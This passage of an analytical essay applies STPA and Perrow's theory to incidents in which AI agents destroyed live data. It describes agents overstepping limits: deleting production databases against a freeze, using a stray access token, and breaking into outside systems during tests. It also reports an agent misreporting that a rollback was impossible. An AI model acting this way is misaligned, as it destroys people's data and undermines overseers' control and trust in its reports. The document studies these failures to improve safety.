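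Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, go through the parts of a control loop and ask how each could fail when it contains AI. They point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. The cloud agent, for example, controls environments while an engineer controls the agent, so the analysis must also cover the engineer's model of the agent. They demonstrate their approach on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. They say they have not yet fully covered systems with several agents, and many companies would need that coverage.

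Language models make mistakes when they do the analysis themselves. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or fewer of the entries were correct. They report high accuracy for their own tool, which gives the model the control diagram and the full lists of losses and hazards. But they tested it on a case study from the STPA handbook, which the model may have read in training. Their main measure was how many entries an engineer accepted as valid, and an engineer can strike out a wrong entry much more easily than notice a missing one.

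Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, address part of this problem. Their program creates a blank for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill it or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a combination. But the model also writes the list of controllers and actions, and if it leaves out the release manager, no blank will show the omission. The tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system.

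Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included an altered system description that steered the analysis, a report emailed before anyone had corrected its errors, and a comparison of two models' analyses that reported complete disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Any company that uses one AI system to check another could have such problems.

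These papers rely on a worked example, an imaginary agency, a handbook case and sets of test prompts. Such tests can show that STPA can be applied to AI systems and finds plausible dangers, but not that those dangers actually occur. A stronger test would resemble the one at the fertiliser plant, where the STPA team did not know about the fire. Researchers could collect incidents involving AI agents, give analysts only what was known about each system beforehand, and count how often they listed the action that did the damage and the variable the agent lacked. Researchers would also need to include systems without incidents, to see how many of the listed dangers never occurred.

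### Variables that nobody thought of

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development. It can when the unknown follows from something already in the analysis. A team worried only about wrongful deletions might never think of the forgotten customer records, but they will if they ask what happens when the agent withholds the command. The four categories cover every kind of unsafe action, but they do not guarantee a complete list of the contexts that become the agent's variables.

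The handbook gives an example of this difficulty from Washington state, where a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Rental cars on a ferry moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them. The drivers could not leave when the ferry docked, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had accurate information about the engine and the movement, but its designers had not included whether the car was on a ferry. An analyst who asked when disabling a car would be dangerous might have thought of ferries, especially in a region full of islands, but the method would not have required them to.

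The control structure also deliberately leaves out some connections. Leveson and Thomas note that it usually omits purely physical ones, such as which components are close together or how a fire would spread. Closeness is the first feature on Perrow's list of what makes a system complex, and it was what mattered on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. Two cloud environments can be close in a similar sense if they share an encryption key, the secret code needed to read their data, even if neither sends the other commands or feedback. If the agent deletes one environment and its key, the other's backups survive but nobody can read them. The agent could have correct values for all five variables and still cause this permanent loss.

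Analysts can also look for the right hazard and miss it because they use a poor measure. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a program that selected patients for extra care, judging how ill they were by the cost of their past treatment. Its developers were looking out for bias, but Black patients in the United States incur lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs.

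A company can discover some of these missing variables by making deletion gradual. System administrators sometimes switch a machine off for a while before removing it, to see whether anyone complains. Once all five variables indicated that a deletion was safe, the agent could switch off the environment and disable its key for two weeks. If the other environment's backups became unreadable, anyone who tried to use them in that time would find out while the agent could still reverse the change. This method would not reveal a recovery procedure that runs once a year, and it does not work for actions that nobody can undo, such as adding catalyst to a reactor.

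## Failures of automated controllers and AI agents in live systems

Late on 19 October 2025, a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, databases and other computing services, emptied one address record and caused a disruption that lasted more than fourteen hours. No AI agent was involved, but the case is a useful starting point because AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what each program did and when, which few reports of agents' failures do.

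### An empty address record

A program that wants to use an AWS service looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS) and gets back a list of network addresses. Many AWS services rely on one called DynamoDB, a database. Amazon keeps adding and replacing the machines behind DynamoDB, so it used two kinds of program to keep the database's DNS records up to date. A Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic, and an Enactor copied the latest plan into DNS. AWS ran three independent Enactors in separate groups of data centres in case one failed.

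Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one in force. Suppose one copy picked up plan 50 (the numbers are invented) and passed this check. Unusual delays then slowed its work through the list of records while the Planner wrote many more plans. A second copy picked up plan 80, applied it quickly to every record, and started a clean-up to delete plans much older than plan 80. At about the same moment, the delayed copy reached the main DynamoDB record for Northern Virginia and replaced plan 80 with plan 50. The clean-up then deleted plan 50 as too old, which removed every address from the record. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

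Engineers found the empty record within 50 minutes and restored it by 2.25 a.m. Servers that customers were already running stayed healthy throughout, but the recovery caused a new problem. One AWS program manages the physical servers by holding a lease on each, a claim that it must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and the program made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4.14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which had its leases back by 5.28.

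Customers could start new servers again, but another system now had a backlog of network settings to send out, so some of the new servers had no network connection. A program that checks the health of load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, brought these servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Its checks then failed on equipment that was working properly. The program removed the equipment from the directory, put it back after the next successful check, and removed it again. The extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered an automatic safeguard that took even more capacity out of service. Engineers switched the safeguard off at 9.36 a.m.

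| Event | Main feature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Enactor overwrites a newer plan | False process model | Its check was out of date |
| Clean-up deletes the plan in use | Complexity | Copies meant as backups affected each other through a shared record |
| New connections to DynamoDB fail at once | Tight coupling | Many services depended on one record |
| Lease renewals pile up | Tight coupling | Each renewal had to finish within a time limit |
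| Sound equipment fails its checks | False process model | The check could not tell a faulty machine from one waiting for its settings |
| Failed checks slow the checking | Complexity | A feedback loop |

The delay and the clean-up would probably each have been harmless alone, as Perrow's definition of a system accident requires. His suspicion of redundancy also fits, since a single Enactor could not have overwritten another's work. But the flaw was ordinary, and a designer could have removed it by making the program compare the two plans again at the moment of writing. Leveson would point out that the Enactor lacked only one piece of feedback, which was already in the directory.

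The engineers recovered by loosening the coupling, mainly by admitting less work at a time. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the flaw, and announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed checks. A smaller failure that night shows that wrong feedback can be worse than none. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass the account system if that system did not respond. The account system returned invalid answers instead, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

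AWS wrote this account itself and does not explain why the first Enactor was slow. But it admits the design flaw and the missing recovery procedure, which makes the account more credible than if AWS had blamed only bad luck.

Some engineers want AI agents to handle such incidents. Boris Tane, who has started a company for the purpose, proposes that agents answer alerts first and call a person only when they meet something novel. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that running a live system means taking control actions to keep it healthy, so an agent on call is an automated controller. He adds that agents are among the most complex software people have built, so using them this way puts a complex controller on top of a complex process. Tane's rule also depends on the agent recognising that a situation is novel. The delayed Enactor's only check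 had succeeded, so it had no sign that anything unusual had happened.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze and the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capital letters.

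According to Fortune (2025), the agent said afterwards that it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing. It may have concluded that the database was empty or broken, but neither account establishes this. The database was in fact full. It was also live, because Replit then used the same database for previews, testing and production (the version real users depend on), as Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports. Lemkin had not realised this either. Nothing in the design of the service stopped a command meant for testing from reaching live data.

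The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, a mistake that could have done more damage. He believed it at first but later recovered the data himself. SaaStr attributes the false claim partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation, though The Stack found the rollback feature described in the public quick-start guide. In Leveson's terms, the agent was wrong about how the process could change, and it passed that error on to the person supervising it.

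Replit designed the service, and Lemkin controlled the agent through his instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced separate databases for development and live use. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything and, according to NDTV, an investigation into what had happened. Most of the other details come from Lemkin, who also noted that although the records were real, the app was only a demonstration.

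### Amazon's Kiro outage

The imaginary company in the hazard analysis let an agent delete and rebuild its environments. A similar case occurred at Amazon in December 2025. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, engineers let an agent called Kiro change a system that customers use to examine their AWS costs. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours.

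Amazon published a rebuttal describing a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions, caused by misconfigured access controls. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon had told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Engineers would normally need a second person's approval in such cases, but employees told the newspaper that they had not needed it here. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

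The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Permissions explain why the deletion was possible, and the newspaper's sources describe how it came about. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But if the sources are right, Kiro itself chose deletion as the solution, whereas an ordinary tool deletes what an engineer tells it to.

Neither account describes the agent's model of the environment. The agent may have represented the system as unused, or rebuilding as a matter of minutes, or it may have correctly predicted that customers would lose the service and gone ahead. These possibilities call for different remedies, and only Amazon's internal records could show which was true. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists Amazon's rebuttal alongside coverage of the newspaper's story but does not resolve the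 dispute.

### The returned state file

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, published a much fuller account of his own case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move another website to AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, which is almost literally its process model.

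Grigorev had changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of his existing infrastructure and began creating everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer so the agent could use it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old file replaced the current one.

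The agent then had trouble with the remaining duplicates and said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because Terraform had created them. That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it continue. But the command removes what the state file lists, which now included the live course platform. The agent destroyed the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network and servers around it, and the automatic backups disappeared too.

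The agent believed the command would remove only duplicates, which was true until the agent restored Terraform's state file. Although the restored file gave Terraform a better model of the live platform, it made the agent's model of Terraform wrong. This is a small case of asynchronous evolution. The agent could have caught the mistake by rereading the state file or listing what Terraform was about to destroy.

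Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The resulting missing file explains the duplicates, but the platform could not have been deleted until the file was restored. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a series of individually reasonable decisions. The case resembles one of Perrow's system accidents, since it involved a missing file, a restored file, an agent that could act without asking, and backups that disappeared along with what they protected. Grigorev had also put the new site in the same infrastructure as the old one, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. This made it possible for work on one site to destroy the other.

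Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had not fully tested. AWS found a copy he could not see and restored the database after 24 hours. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, and a program checks every night that a backup can be restored to a working database.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy used for testing. When it found mismatched login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.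 It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took one request and nine seconds.

When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, which held live data, or read Railway's documentation. Crane wrongly thought the token could only add and remove web domains, and he did not know that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself. The interface warned neither of them. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

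*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, differs from Crane's on several points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the site's design made it hard to tell which to choose. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, had restored a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab reports that Railway also kept copies elsewhere and later recovered all the data. Crane was angry and had contacted lawyers, while Railway was defending its reputation and promoted its own tools for agents in the same article.

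Abdelwahab also reports that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas deletion through the programming interface was immediate. In Perrow's terms, the coupling was loose or tight depending on which route a controller used, and agents tend to use the programming interface. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. This supports Leveson's view that coupling is often a design choice.

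Abdelwahab also claims that an agent that makes a mistake tends to carry on, whereas a person stops and asks for help. Some agents in Vending-Bench did carry on, but a Claude agent asked for help after a mistake in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent was correcting page numbers for William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, when it accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. It left him a note naming the files and asking whether he could restore them, and he did. The note helped Baude recover his files, whereas the false claim about rollback had not helped Lemkin recover his data.

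### Not knowing and disregarding

These cases mix two kinds of failure. An agent may lack a fact, or it may have the fact and act against it.

| Case | What the agent apparently did not know | What it had been given or had done |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Why its queries came back empty, and that the deletion could be undone | Repeated orders to change nothing |
| Kiro | Unpublished | Unpublished |
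| DataTalks.Club | That the state file now listed the live platform | It had unpacked the file itself |
| PocketOS | That the volume held live data | Rules against guessing and against some destructive commands |

Better feedback would help with everything in the middle column, but it would not have stopped the Replit agent from breaking the freeze. The agent already had the instruction, so neither Perrow nor Leveson can explain the failure by its ignorance. Leveson's theory does explain why the command took effect. The freeze was a safety constraint that existed only as words in a conversation, and according to SaaStr, Replit had no means of enforcing it. But the theory does not explain why the agent issued the command. Perrow's nearest category is the calculated risk, but nothing published about Replit shows that the agent made such a calculation.

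It can also be hard to tell whether a language model overlooked a rule or overrode it, because an instruction can be in the text the model is working from and still have little influence on its next action. The agent's explanation is weak evidence, since the model writes it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about that case because the chatbot supplied some of the details.

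In its confession, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and Crane accepts this. But the rule it quoted about destructive commands concerned Git, a program that tracks versions of files, and did not mention storage volumes. The agent applied the rule to its own action only afterwards. It plainly broke the instruction not to guess. It also broke the spirit of the Git rule, but the quoted text does not support counting that as a deliberate violation.

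An experiment can distinguish between possible causes of a failure better than the agent's own account can. ITmedia's *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト* describes how researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt 108 reported incidents in an offline environment. For each, they also made a matching version without the supposed cause, to see whether the harm went away. A program judged the results from the final state of the files and data, not from the agent's own report. The researchers reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 tests, though some of these needed older or weaker models or an adjusted set-up. The five current models repeated the mistakes at most about 30 per cent of the time.

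In 62 of the tests there was no attacker. The agents were doing what somebody had asked and missed ordinary traps, such as a live database shared with the tests or a payment in the wrong unit. Of 72 cases that did real harm, 23 happened because an agent acted on the wrong target and 21 because an agent could take a serious action without a check or limit, together about 61 per cent.

The researchers also tried repeating rules such as "do not change this" in the user's instructions, and most of the harm remained. The agents may have ignored the rules, or they may have mistaken the live database for the test copy. An agent that makes this mistake can break a rule against changing the live database while believing it is obeying. To distinguish these failures, the researchers would have to tell the agent which database was live and see whether it still made the change.

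Security tests also raise the question of what an agent takes its surroundings to be. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* quotes the head of the testing firm, Irregular Security, attributing such incidents to isolation that his company had not set up as intended. His explanation does not cover what the models believed, but if they still took what they found to be part of the exercise, the testers had given them a false model of their surroundings. In the same month OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI described this as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve a test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

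Even a developer with full records may not find the cause of a failure. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written unauthorised scripts after its context, the text it was working from, was reset. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training but said it was uncertain. The reset might instead suggest that the agent had lost track of its situation.

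### What the reports leave out

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from people with a stake in them. Amazon and Railway sell services to developers who use agents, so both have reason to blame settings. An owner who has lost data may blame the supplier, as Crane mostly does, or himself, as Grigorev does. Hindsight also affects these accounts, as it does reports of industrial accidents.

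Sometimes it is unclear whether an AI agent was involved. In October 2026 the finished edit of a Swedish television series, *The Challenge*, disappeared weeks before its broadcast. Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent with access to the production company's server had deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and a failed backup. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out that AI played a part. Nobody has published what the agent's task was or how it interpreted the files.

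Reporters also select cases that make a good story, such as a live database vanishing in nine seconds or an agent that apologises. In July 2026 the Russian site SecurityLab published *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), which describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a live database for the test one, with backups that saved only part of the data. An agent that fails to delete customer records it should have deleted sometimes does as much harm, but nobody notices at the time. Published incidents therefore mostly involve actions that should not have been taken, and they provide little evidence about failures to act.

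The largest count comes from the security company Cyera, whose *Agent-Inflicted Damage* identifies 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. According to a Russian news report, РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, found 344 that concerned companies, and recorded real damage in 137, of which 65 involved deleted data.

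Those numbers cannot give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the deletions that agents carried out correctly. The 65 bad deletions would be about one in 15,000 if agents had carried out a million deletions for companies in that period, and about one in 15 million if they had carried out a billion. Unreported cases would raise either rate by an unknown amount.

Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. The remedy is sensible, though Cyera sells tools for controlling agents and so has an interest in recommending it. Confirmation works when the person knows something the agent does not. Grigorev read the agent's plan to use the destroy command before it ran and saw no reason to object, because he also thought it would delete only duplicates. Lemkin, like the agent, did not know that a single database served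 every purpose. A confirmation that listed the items to be deleted would have been a better check than one that only asked for permission.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools than without them. That could be true, and Amazon could test it using its records of who changed what. It could compare failures per thousand changes for engineers working with and without agents on systems of similar difficulty. Amazon has not published such a comparison.
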